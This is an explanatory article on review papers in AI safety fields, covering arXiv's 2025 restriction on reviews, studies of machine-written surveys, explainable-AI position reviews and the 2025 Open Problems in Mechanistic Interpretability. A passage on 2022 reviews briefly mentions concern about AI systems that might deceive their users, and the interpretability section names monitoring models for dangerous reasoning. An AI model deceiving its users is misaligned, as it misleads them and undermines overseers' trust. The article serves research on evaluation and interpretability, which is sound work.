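# Review papers in alignment subfields: who writes them, how they judge rival methods and what research they prompt

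## What a subfield review is and how it gets published

A subfield review is a paper that sums up the research on one technical problem or one family of methods. Its authors sort and judge what others have published and often say what should come next, but they usually report no new experiments. In AI safety, the research that aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, one review might cover ways to stop a chatbot inventing citations, and another, ways to make it forget how to build a weapon. Newcomers use these papers to learn about a subfield. *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (Smyth and Cunningham, 2025) notes that a good review also exposes gaps in the research and suggests directions for filling them.

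### The six research areas

Most recent work in these areas is about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as assistants.

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a neural network gives the output it does. Some apply a separate method after training to explain the network's decisions, which is called post-hoc explanation. Others study the network's internal computations directly, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Learning from human feedback means training a model on people's judgements of its outputs. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, and then train the LLM to produce answers that score highly.

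Hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported, and researchers in that area measure it, look for its causes and try to reduce it. Robustness is whether a model still behaves as intended when someone tries to break it, especially with a jailbreak, an input that draws out content the developers trained the model to refuse. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or abilities. Model editing, a closely related technique, changes one specific fact or behaviour without retraining. Evaluation covers building tests for models and examining their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim.

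### Kinds of review

The most common kind of review is the taxonomy survey, which mainly sorts published methods or problems into categories. For example, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee, Frieske and colleagues, 2023) separates output that contradicts the source text from output that the source text can neither confirm nor refute. An open-problems paper, such as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai, Batson and colleagues, 2025), starts from what a field cannot yet do and aims to direct later work. A position review surveys a literature to argue for a thesis about it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reviews the reasons people gave for wanting interpretable models and argues that they were using one word for several different things.

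Computer security has its own kind of review, the "systematization of knowledge" (SoK) paper. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, has invited such papers since 2010. Its organisers want a new viewpoint on an established area, strong evidence for or against a long-held belief, or a convincing taxonomy, and they reject surveys that offer none of these. *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), by Papernot, McDaniel, Sinha and colleagues, is an early example for AI. It organises attacks and defences using a common description of what an attacker knows and can do. The kinds of review overlap, since most open-problems papers contain a taxonomy and many taxonomy surveys end with a list of open problems.

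People who study scientific publishing divide reviews differently, by how the authors gathered their material. Smyth and Cunningham use three classes. In a systematic review, the authors start with a focused question and set explicit rules for which studies to include, so that another team could repeat the work and reach roughly the same findings. A meta-analysis also pools the numbers from several studies into one estimate, which works only if those studies share a method. Any other review is a narrative review, which is less formal, harder to reproduce, and more open to the authors' opinions. Computer scientists rarely have studies similar enough to pool, and most reviews of AI safety topics are narrative.

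### Where reviews appear

Machine learning papers usually appear first on arXiv, a free online server where researchers post manuscripts before peer review. Cornell University ran it until July 2026, when it became an independent nonprofit. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees check that each submission is scholarly and of interest to the field, but they do not referee it. The time this saves matters a great deal for a review. Ji and colleagues posted their hallucination survey in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the journal version came out in 2023.

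That journal was *ACM Computing Surveys*, which the Association for Computing Machinery devotes to surveys and tutorials. A newer outlet, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, takes submissions year-round and publishes the referees' reports. Its editors ask whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They do not insist on novelty, which suits survey writers. They can also give a "survey certification" to accepted surveys they consider exceptionally thorough or insightful. Security conferences take SoK papers, and the International Conference on Machine Learning has run a separate track for position papers since 2024.

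### arXiv's rule of October 2025

On 31 October 2025, Kat Boboris announced for arXiv in *Attention Authors* that the computer science category would no longer consider review articles or position papers until a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. Authors have to supply proof of this, and moderators will probably reject a paper without it. Ordinary research papers are exempt. The AI news site The Decoder noted that this exemption covers research on the social effects of technology.

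arXiv made the change because of the volume of submissions. Its staff told readers that they were receiving hundreds of reviews a month and that LLMs had made such papers easy to produce on demand. According to the news site 404 Media, they described many of them as "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues". They also presented the change as stricter enforcement of an old policy. This is partly right, since arXiv's page *Policies for specific content types* doesn't list review articles among the content it typically accepts or the content it typically refuses, and moderators had let them in at their discretion, for instance when a known researcher had written one. But moderators had used that discretion generously. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) estimates that the computer science category took in about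 12,000 reviews and position papers in 2025, or a thousand a month, and calls the new practice a de facto change of policy.

One objection is that the rule hurts early-career authors. A doctoral student can write a survey with a few months of reading and no computing budget, and could previously post it and find readers while it was under review at a journal. Now both students and established researchers have to wait, but established researchers can send drafts to colleagues who will read them because they recognize the name. The argument is plausible, though nobody has good numbers for it. Elazar and Antoniak tried to find out which authors the rule affects by matching papers to profiles in OpenAlex, an online library catalogue. They checked 20 of the author profiles by hand and found errors in nine, mostly because the catalogue had merged people with similar names, and they moved the results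 based on the profiles to an appendix with strong caveats.

Staff at the Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by inviting the university's computer scientists to deposit reviews there and receive a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a document easy to cite. Depositing a review there helps much less with visibility, since few researchers browse a university repository for new papers.

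The effect also varies by subject. Elazar and Antoniak used an existing LLM to identify reviews, which they defined to include position papers, from the titles and abstracts of about 138,000 computer science papers from 2020 to 2025. On papers they had labelled by hand, the LLM had an F1 score of 92%, which accounts for both missed reviews and papers wrongly identified as reviews.

| arXiv category | Reviews and position papers | Papers estimated as machine-written |
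|---|---|---|
| Computers & Society | 49.2% | 20.2% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 15.8% | 13.0% |
| Cryptography & Security | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Computation & Language | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Machine Learning | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| Computer Vision | 2.4% | 7.0% |

Elazar and Antoniak warn that Computers & Society could lose half its papers. Half is an upper limit, because arXiv still accepts reviews that have passed peer review, and their data do not separate those from the rest. Among the subjects in the OpenAlex catalogue, "safety research" had the highest share of reviews, at 59.7%. The label is not specific to AI safety, and OpenAlex had assigned the wrong topic to two of the 20 papers Elazar and Antoniak checked, but the figure suggests that people who write about safety rely on reviews more than engineers do. Technical work on interpretability or RLHF is mostly in the Machine Learning and Computation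 & Language categories, where reviews are a small minority.

### Machine-written and redundant surveys

arXiv published no data to support its claim about LLMs, and Elazar and Antoniak set out to test it. They used two detectors. One, the Alpha estimator, looks at the adjectives in a large group of papers and estimates what fraction of the group an LLM wrote or altered. The other, a commercial classifier named Pangram, judges papers one at a time. Both showed more machine-written text in reviews. By Pangram's reckoning the share among computer science reviews rose from 7.4% in 2023 to 43.3% in 2025, while among other papers it rose from 2.7% to 23.3%. The Alpha estimates for 2025 were lower, at 28.2% and 18.9%.

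So arXiv was right that the problem is worse in reviews, but there are too few reviews to account for most of it. For 2025, Elazar and Antoniak put the number of machine-written reviews at 4,783 and other machine-written papers at 26,801, nearly six times as many. (Their published percentages and totals do not multiply out exactly to these counts, but the ratio is about six either way.) They conclude that the ban makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. This goes a little too far. arXiv's complaint was partly about quality, and a detector cannot distinguish a lazy bibliography from a careful survey whose author asked an LLM to tidy the English. The totals also do not show that moderators picked the wrong target, only that they picked a small one, since banning all other papers would defeat the purpose of having arXiv.

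These percentages should be read with care. Elazar and Antoniak counted a paper as machine-written even if Pangram labelled it only "Possibly AI", and they ran the main analysis on titles and abstracts. When they ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had labelled machine-written, it gave the same result for 59% of the ordinary papers and 51% of the reviews. Many authors seem to have used an LLM to write the abstract and little else. The Alpha estimator produced false positives, especially for reviews. It estimated that 13.1% of reviews from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in general use, were machine-written, compared with 1.9% of other papers, evidently because survey prose already resembled LLM prose. Elazar and Antoniak corrected for this by setting a separate baseline for each type of paper.

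Smyth and Cunningham report a similar finding, but it is weaker because they made no such correction. They took almost 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024, across 23 fields, and counted how often abstracts used 300 words typical of LLMs ("delve", "intricacies", "meticulous"), subtracting each field's 2020 average. Among the 2024 papers that used such words most heavily, the median score was 0.984 for reviews and 0.974 for regular papers. This gap is tiny, though it was clearer when they compared papers within each field, and it was among the largest in computer science. Because each field had a single baseline for both reviews and regular papers, part of the gap may reflect how people have always written reviews. The differences they found between kinds of review are harder to explain away. Narrative reviews scored highest, at 1.073, while systematic reviews and meta-analyses scored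 below ordinary research papers.

Redundancy among reviews predates LLMs. Smyth and Cunningham found that between 2000 and 2024 the yearly output of regular papers grew 2.6-fold, narrative reviews 4.4-fold, meta-analyses 29-fold and systematic reviews 40-fold. They link the later part of that growth to software that speeds up such work and to the extra citations that reviews attract. The best evidence that reviews duplicate each other comes from medicine, where the epidemiologist John Ioannidis reported in 2016 that researchers had repeated some meta-analyses more than 20 times. Smyth and Cunningham give no comparable count for computer science, but they show that the share of reviews there is growing by 4 to 5% a year, among the fastest rates of any field.

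In May 2026 the arXiv moderator Thomas Dietterich announced a one-year ban for authors who submit LLM output without checking it, Maruccia reported for the technology site TechSpot. The ban is one of two measures arXiv added that year for every kind of paper. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations of papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Fabricated references are a particular risk in surveys, which may cite hundreds of works.

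Then on 1 October, as a stopgap, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv had received 40,363 papers in September, up from 20,569 in the same month two years earlier. Because the cap applies only to the person who submits, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. The September totals cover all of arXiv's subjects, so they cannot show whether the 2025 rule reduced the number of computer science reviews. They do show that the rule did not stop the overall rise in submissions, which is roughly what Elazar and Antoniak's count would suggest. Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on the papers that moderators reject but did not get it, so outsiders cannot tell how many reviews the rule has stopped.

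### Four questions to ask of a review

A review's judgements can be unsound even if a journal accepted it and a detector flagged nothing. Four questions can help a reader assess the judgements in any of the kinds of review described above.

Some review authors are method developers, who invented or maintain a method that the review assesses. Others are outsiders with no method of their own under review. Developers know the practical difficulties but stand to gain from a favourable verdict, and researchers disagree about which group writes better reviews.

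In a systematic review, the authors explain how they selected works by stating the databases, search terms and grounds for exclusion. Writers of narrative reviews often state none of this, so a reader cannot tell whether they left out a paper because it was weak, unknown to them or inconvenient.

To compare rival methods, many review authors copy results from the original papers. Each team chose its own models, data and tests, so two numbers side by side in a table may not measure the same thing. A neutral comparison, in which people who invented none of the methods test them under equal conditions, provides far better evidence but takes far more work.

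A review's advice on what to research next is the easiest part to check a few years later. By then other researchers have either followed it or ignored it, and where they followed it, there are results to look at.

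## Explainable AI position reviews from 2016 to 2022 and what later interpretability took from them

Interpretability researchers were arguing about basic terms years before anyone called their work "mechanistic". Between 2016 and 2022, several of them published reviews that both surveyed and criticized the field, which was then mostly called explainable AI. The field typically studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as those that label photographs or predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Later reviewers mostly write about much larger language models, but they have inherited the arguments about what counts as an explanation and how to test one.

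### What "interpretable" means

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016), then at the University of California, San Diego, found no agreed definition of interpretability behind a claim he often read, that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. (A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.) The reasons for wanting interpretable models included trust, fairness and clues about cause and effect.

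He thought these reasons had one thing in common, which is that people ask for an interpretation when a model's score on test data leaves out something they care about. One of his examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But using the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that was protecting them.

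Lipton sorted the existing ideas into two families, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and he divided it into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, as when a branch in a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably settles on a single solution. Post-hoc explanations need not show how the model works. They include written justifications, lists of similar past cases, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output.

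Under these distinctions, linear models keep a clear advantage over deep networks only in algorithmic transparency. Nobody can simulate a linear model with thousands of inputs, and a linear model that rivals a deep network often needs heavily engineered inputs that mean little on their own. Weights on plainly labelled inputs can also mislead. For example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. Lipton added that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency and explain their decisions post hoc.

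He asked authors to say which sense of the word they meant. He also asked anyone offering a post-hoc explanation to state its purpose and show that the explanation achieved it. Other reviews soon adopted his categories. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), for example, also separates transparency from post-hoc explanation.

### How to test an explanation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) addressed what the evidence for interpretability should look like, which Lipton had said little about. Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years, but in Doshi-Velez and Kim's view most evaluations still relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They defined interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms and sorted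 possible tests by how closely each involved real people and real tasks.

| Kind of evaluation | What the researchers do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Ask experts to do their real job with the explanation, such as doctors diagnosing patients | Slow and expensive |
| Human-grounded | Give lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation | The simple task may omit what matters in the real one |
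| Functionally-grounded | Score the explanation by a formal proxy, such as how few rules it contains | Means little unless earlier human experiments support the proxy |

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted results at each level to inform the others. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in each cell. Once enough cells were filled, a statistical technique called matrix factorization could reveal which features of a task, such as time pressure or the user's expertise, determine what kind of explanation works. They admitted that this would be expensive, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application. They also gave a more practical rule that the evaluation should match the claim. For example, someone who claims that a method helps doctors has to test it on doctors' work.

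Their human-grounded category contains two different kinds of experiment. In one, people see two explanations and pick the better one. This measures plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems. In the other, people use an explanation to predict what the model will do. This comes closer to measuring explanation faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the computation the model performed. It is still an imperfect measure, because an explanation can help people predict a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them.

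Lipton had already given an example of the gap. A research team trained one model to choose actions and a second to explain the first model's strategy, using explanations from human players. The second model's explanations could sound right because they resembled what people say, even if they didn't describe how the first model chose its actions.

### The sanity checks

Been Kim then co-authored *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which tested popular saliency methods on image classifiers and showed how badly plausibility can mislead. The simplest method computes the gradient, which is how much a category's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods modify the gradient. "Gradient times input" multiplies it by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation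 discards negative values as it works back through the network. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, near the output, and Guided GradCAM combines it with Guided Backpropagation to get finer detail.

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the network had learned was left. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact. After each change they compared the saliency map with the original, because a map that shows what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

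In the second test, they randomly shuffled all the labels in the training set and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They gave the example of a set of CT scans. If an explanation stays the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses, it can't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

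Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and in the first test their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model. Results were mixed for integrated gradients and gradient times input. A viewer could still make out a bird in their maps after the researchers randomized many layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against a category, were scrambled almost at once.

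The mixed results show that the test's verdict depends on how one measures similarity, which is a weakness. On a measure of image structure, GradCAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed, yet Adebayo and colleagues count GradCAM as a pass. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also points out that the similarity scores sometimes didn't match how similar the maps looked. Passing doesn't show that an explanation is right, since a method that turned a network's weights into meaningless noise would pass easily. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

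The paper's modest claims help explain why reviewers keep citing it. Its tests are easy to run, need no human subjects and work on almost any explanation method. Most formal proxies need human experiments to validate them, but this one needs only a logical argument, because a map that ignores a model's weights cannot help anyone debug the model. Seven years later, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the weight-randomization test on a new method.

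### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University went further in her response to unreliable explanations, arguing in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, developers should stop explaining black boxes and build models that people can read. She defined a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or a trade secret.

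Her first premise is that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age and prior arrests. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences.

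An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of adding a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard, but CORELS finished it in under a minute on the Florida data.

Rudin also suggested why simple, accurate models might be common. Any dataset has a "Rashomon set" of models about as accurate as the best one. Because data are finite, this set is often large, and a large and varied set probably includes a simple model. She only suspected this, and she acknowledged that the simple model might be hard to find.

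The second premise is that explanations of black boxes are unfaithful. Rudin argued that if an explanation matched a model's computation completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong a tenth of the time, a user can't tell when. Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction can give the wrong reasons. For example, a model that predicts arrests may use age and criminal history but not race. Since these correlate with race in the data, the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match the predictions and still misdescribe the model. Rudin accused the news organisation ProPublica of this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS.

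The argument about perfect explanations works only if a faithful explanation has to reproduce every step. A description can leave out detail without getting anything wrong, as a road map does. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) summarizes causal abstraction, a theory under which a simpler causal model can faithfully simplify a more detailed one. So a faithful explanation shorter than the model is possible, though researchers still have to show that a particular explanation is faithful.

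Rudin partly anticipates this reply in her third premise, that explanations often leave out too much. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph, one giving the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute, and they look almost the same. A user can see from them which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

The last two premises are about using a model in practice. A judge who knows that a crime was unusually serious cannot tell how to adjust a black-box score, and may not realise that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Clerical mistakes are also more likely with complicated models. If a form has 130 entries and staff have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. These are good reasons to prefer a short model, but they concern secrecy and size more than explanations.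 Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it, which makes it a weak example of what is wrong with explaining neural networks.

Rudin answered several objections in the same paper. Interpretable models take more expertise and computing to build, but she thought this mattered less than avoiding a bad decision about someone's freedom. She argued that publishing a score need not lead people to game it, because a well-designed score should rise only when people improve the thing it measures. Some defenders of black boxes think it is enough to tell an applicant what would have changed the result, such as having $1,000 less debt. Rudin objected that the smallest useful change differs from person to person and may depend on facts outside the database. She had no technical answer to companies that profit from secrecy, so she proposed a rule against deploying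 a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

Lipton had already made the best case for the other side. He warned that insisting on transparency could mean giving up models that would improve health care, and he saw post-hoc explanation as a way to study a model without losing accuracy. Rudin's examples weaken this argument for tabular data. For images, she offered a network that compares parts of a picture with learned prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay, and is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. She gave no evidence about models that generate text.

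Rudin was a critic who also developed methods. She had worked on CORELS, the prototype network and the interpretable model that won a prize in a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers had asked for explanations of black boxes. Her experience makes her account of the practical obstacles valuable, but a neutral comparison would be better evidence that simple models perform as well as complex ones.

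She was also unusually hostile to reviews. She observed that nobody writes reviews of accuracy measures, and that interpretability depends just as much on the application. She said she had not found one recent review that recognized the difference between interpreting a model and explaining it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, says that review papers have "universally failed" to make this distinction. This is unfair to Lipton, who distinguished transparent models from post-hoc explanations in 2016, although he did not say that either was better.

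### Robustness, planted flaws and the call for benchmarks

By 2022 some review authors were worried about more advanced AI, including systems that might deceive their users. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 300 works on the inside of neural networks and excludes saliency maps of inputs. It sorts methods by whether they explain single weights, neurons, groups of neurons (subnetworks), or the patterns of activity in a whole layer. Within each category, it separates methods that make a network easier to read during training from those that researchers apply afterwards.

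Räuker and colleagues tied interpretability to robustness through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Networks trained to resist such inputs tend to be easier to interpret, and some techniques that make networks more interpretable also make them harder to fool. Adversarial examples can also test interpretations, since a researcher who claims to know what a group of neurons does should be able to design an input that exploits it. If the attack works, it confirms a prediction about the network, which is much stronger evidence than noticing that the images that most activate a neuron look like dogs.

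Räuker and colleagues called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive". They said researchers were treating hypotheses as conclusions, showing only their best examples and working on tiny networks. They wanted methods tested on neurons or tasks chosen at random, or chosen by a critic to be difficult. They also wanted shared benchmarks, which they hoped would do for interpretability what the ImageNet dataset had done for image recognition. One proposal was to plant a flaw in a network and measure whether a method helps a person find it.

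This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation, with debugging as the real task and a known right answer. Its main limit is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than an accidental one. The authors also had some stake in the standard they proposed. Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, both at MIT, had recently developed a way to find attacks on image classifiers, and the survey cites it as an example of useful work.

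### How "mechanistic" became the name of a community

Räuker and colleagues treated mechanistic interpretability as one ambitious direction among many. Chris Olah had coined the term, which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about "circuits", groups of network components that together perform a task. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which researchers had begun to distrust, partly because of the sanity checks.

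Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people now use "mechanistic" in four ways. The narrow technical sense covers work that identifies causal steps inside a network between input and output. The broader technical sense covers any study of a network's internals. One cultural sense covers whatever the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety produces, and the other covers interpretability research in general. A paper can therefore count as mechanistic because of who wrote it, while another that uses the same methods does not.

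Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the split to researchers moving from computer vision to language models. Olah's approach was new in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated. But when his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, specialists in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying their interpretability since at least 2016 and had run a popular workshop on it since 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers often reinvented older methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the same complaint from NLP researchers.

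One good example is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal activations. NLP researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so they added control experiments and began to check their results by intervening on the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that sparse autoencoders, a later tool that breaks activations into items from a learned dictionary, need the same kind of causal check. Both had published in the older tradition and have an interest in its getting credit, but readers can check the claim of priority against the publication dates of the control experiments.

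### Two histories of the field

How a reviewer tells the field's history affects which old results a newcomer looks for. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe three threads that roughly follow the field's changing aims. Researchers in the first built models that were interpretable by design, such as decision trees. As networks grew, a second group asked why a model had made a particular decision, and developed tools such as saliency methods. Mechanistic researchers, in the third, ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. The scheme is clear and easy to remember, and its first two threads correspond closely to Rudin's side and the post-hoc side of the old dispute.

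*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts much earlier, with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 study of which functions certain networks could and could not represent, followed by Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how networks spread a concept across many units. It links sparse autoencoders to research on sparse coding from the 1990s, and circuits to attempts in the same decade to extract simple step-by-step machines from recurrent networks. It also treats the NLP work of 2016 to 2019 as a distinct part of this history, perhaps partly because Saphra is a co-author.

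The longer history shows more clearly where methods came from. It also makes the field's mistakes look recurring, since Barez and colleagues compare arguments over whether attention patterns explain a language model with earlier arguments over saliency maps. A reader of the three-thread version could easily assume that the problems with saliency methods affected only people asking a different question.

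Neither history discusses the position reviews at length. Sharkey and colleagues cite Lipton as well as Doshi-Velez and Kim when they introduce the threads, but only to note that motives and methods vary. The history section by Barez and colleagues cites the sanity checks and the survey by Räuker and colleagues, but not Lipton, Rudin, or Doshi-Velez and Kim.

### Which demands were met

Researchers have partly met Lipton's demand for definitions. They are now more likely to define their terms, but their definitions still differ. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says a valid mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain and make testable predictions. Sharkey and colleagues instead define the field as the study of the mechanisms that let networks generalize.

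Researchers have made more progress on checking that an explanation reflects the model. Besides running randomization tests, they can now change or remove a component and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that mechanistic researchers validate their findings about attention this way more often than earlier researchers did, but add that much current work hardly mentions causality.

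Falsifiability is the clearest example of an earlier demand that was later treated as new. Barez and colleagues credit work from 2025 and 2026 with arguing that interpretability claims should be falsifiable and reproducible. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) had already called for falsifiability in its title, and had named Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, as earlier advocates of rigour. The paper shifted the focus from definitions to research practice because several popular techniques had failed since those earlier calls, and it sought to explain why nobody had noticed sooner.

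The demand for common tests remains largely unmet. In 2022 Räuker and colleagues wrote that no widely accepted benchmarks existed. Four years later Barez and colleagues were still arguing for standardised evaluation, and they proposed a framework with five dimensions. Doshi-Velez and Kim had imagined a large table of tasks and methods, but it would have required many teams to agree on a shared set of tasks, and researchers can publish a new method without such agreement.

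Researchers still pursue Rudin's alternative, but on a smaller scale. Sharkey and colleagues call interpretability by design an active area, and Barez and colleagues review ways to train networks with fewer active connections so that researchers can break them into parts more easily. Even these networks are much harder to check than three rules that a judge could work through by hand.

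## Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025), a commissioned review by its practitioners

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, many of whom helped invent the methods it reviews. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences commissioned the paper, and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research combined the authors' views into one text. Six authors worked at Apollo, including Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai, the corresponding authors. Others came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the start-up Goodfire, the research group EleutherAI, and universities such as MIT, Harvard and Tel Aviv. Sharkey and colleagues counted 18 organisations in their announcement. They posted the paper in January 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version that September with a survey certification.

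A notice in the January version described the text as Apollo's synthesis and warned that the perspectives in it "do not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author" or employer. This is a sensible way to get researchers from competing laboratories to sign one document, but it hides disagreement, because a reader cannot tell whether all 29 authors hold an opinion or only a few do.

Feature splitting is a good example. It happens when a method is given a larger dictionary and breaks one concept into several narrower ones. Sharkey and colleagues count this against the method, then add in brackets that people debate whether it is a problem. They don't say who doubts that it is one or why, though some of the doubters may be co-authors. The abstract of the journal version no longer includes the notice, which makes it even easier to read the review as a joint statement. Readers would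 have learned more from a few short, signed dissents.

### What the review covers

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal. By this standard, a convincing diagram of a network's insides is worth little until someone can use it for one of these purposes.

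Even so, most of the review is about how to do the research. Problems of methods and foundations take up about 18 pages of the journal version. Another eight pages cover applications, such as monitoring a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, finding inputs that trigger unsafe behaviour, and predicting which abilities a model will gain in training. One application is "microscope AI", which means studying a model to find out what it has learned about the world. A model that predicts protein structures, for instance, may have learned something about protein folding that biologists don't know. The last three pages are about socio-technical problems, including how to turn technical results into something policymakers can use.

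### Decompose, describe, validate

Most of the methods section is about reverse engineering, in which researchers take a network apart and work out what each part does. Sharkey and colleagues divide this into three steps: decomposing the network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions.

Suppose a researcher decomposes a network by treating each neuron as one part. She picks a neuron, finds that the images that activate it most strongly are all photographs of fish, and describes it as a fish detector. A full description would also cover the neuron's effect on the rest of the network, such as whether it raises the score for "fish".

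To validate the description, she has to test a prediction that could fail. Sharkey and colleagues mention research in which image models recognized fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. So she might test the neuron on photographs of hands without fish. She could also switch the neuron off and check whether the network gets worse only at recognizing fish.

If the neuron responds to empty hands, her description is wrong, but she can't tell from the test which step to repeat. The neuron may be a hand detector, in which case she needs a better description. Or it may respond to fish and hands for unrelated reasons, in which case it was never a single part and she needs a better decomposition. Researchers have found many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and they call them polysemantic. Attention heads, the components that move information between words in a language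 model, have the same problem.

This is why Sharkey and colleagues spend so long on decomposition. The most popular approach, sparse dictionary learning, looks for meaningful directions in a layer's activations instead of studying neurons one at a time. Sparse autoencoders are one such method. For validation, the review discusses shared benchmarks and "model organisms", networks that many researchers study closely, as biologists study fruit flies.

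### Whether concept-based interpretability gets equal treatment

In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a human concept and look for what corresponds to it in the model. To find "fish", they might collect photographs labelled "fish" and "not fish", record the network's activations on each, and train a probe to tell the two sets apart. If people are holding most of the fish, the probe may learn to detect hands instead. Sharkey and colleagues list this need for carefully chosen data as one of the approach's two main problems. The other is that probes find correlations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about fish, but the network may not use that information.

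The review devotes about 13 pages to reverse engineering and fewer than two to concept-based interpretability. It also includes an opening argument for why researchers need reverse engineering, but no equivalent for concept-based interpretability.

The argument is that networks often solve problems in ways people would not think of. For example, a small transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might add the digits and carry, but a search of the network for a "carry the one" mechanism would probably have found nothing. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves, and researchers understood it only after examining the network's internal workings.

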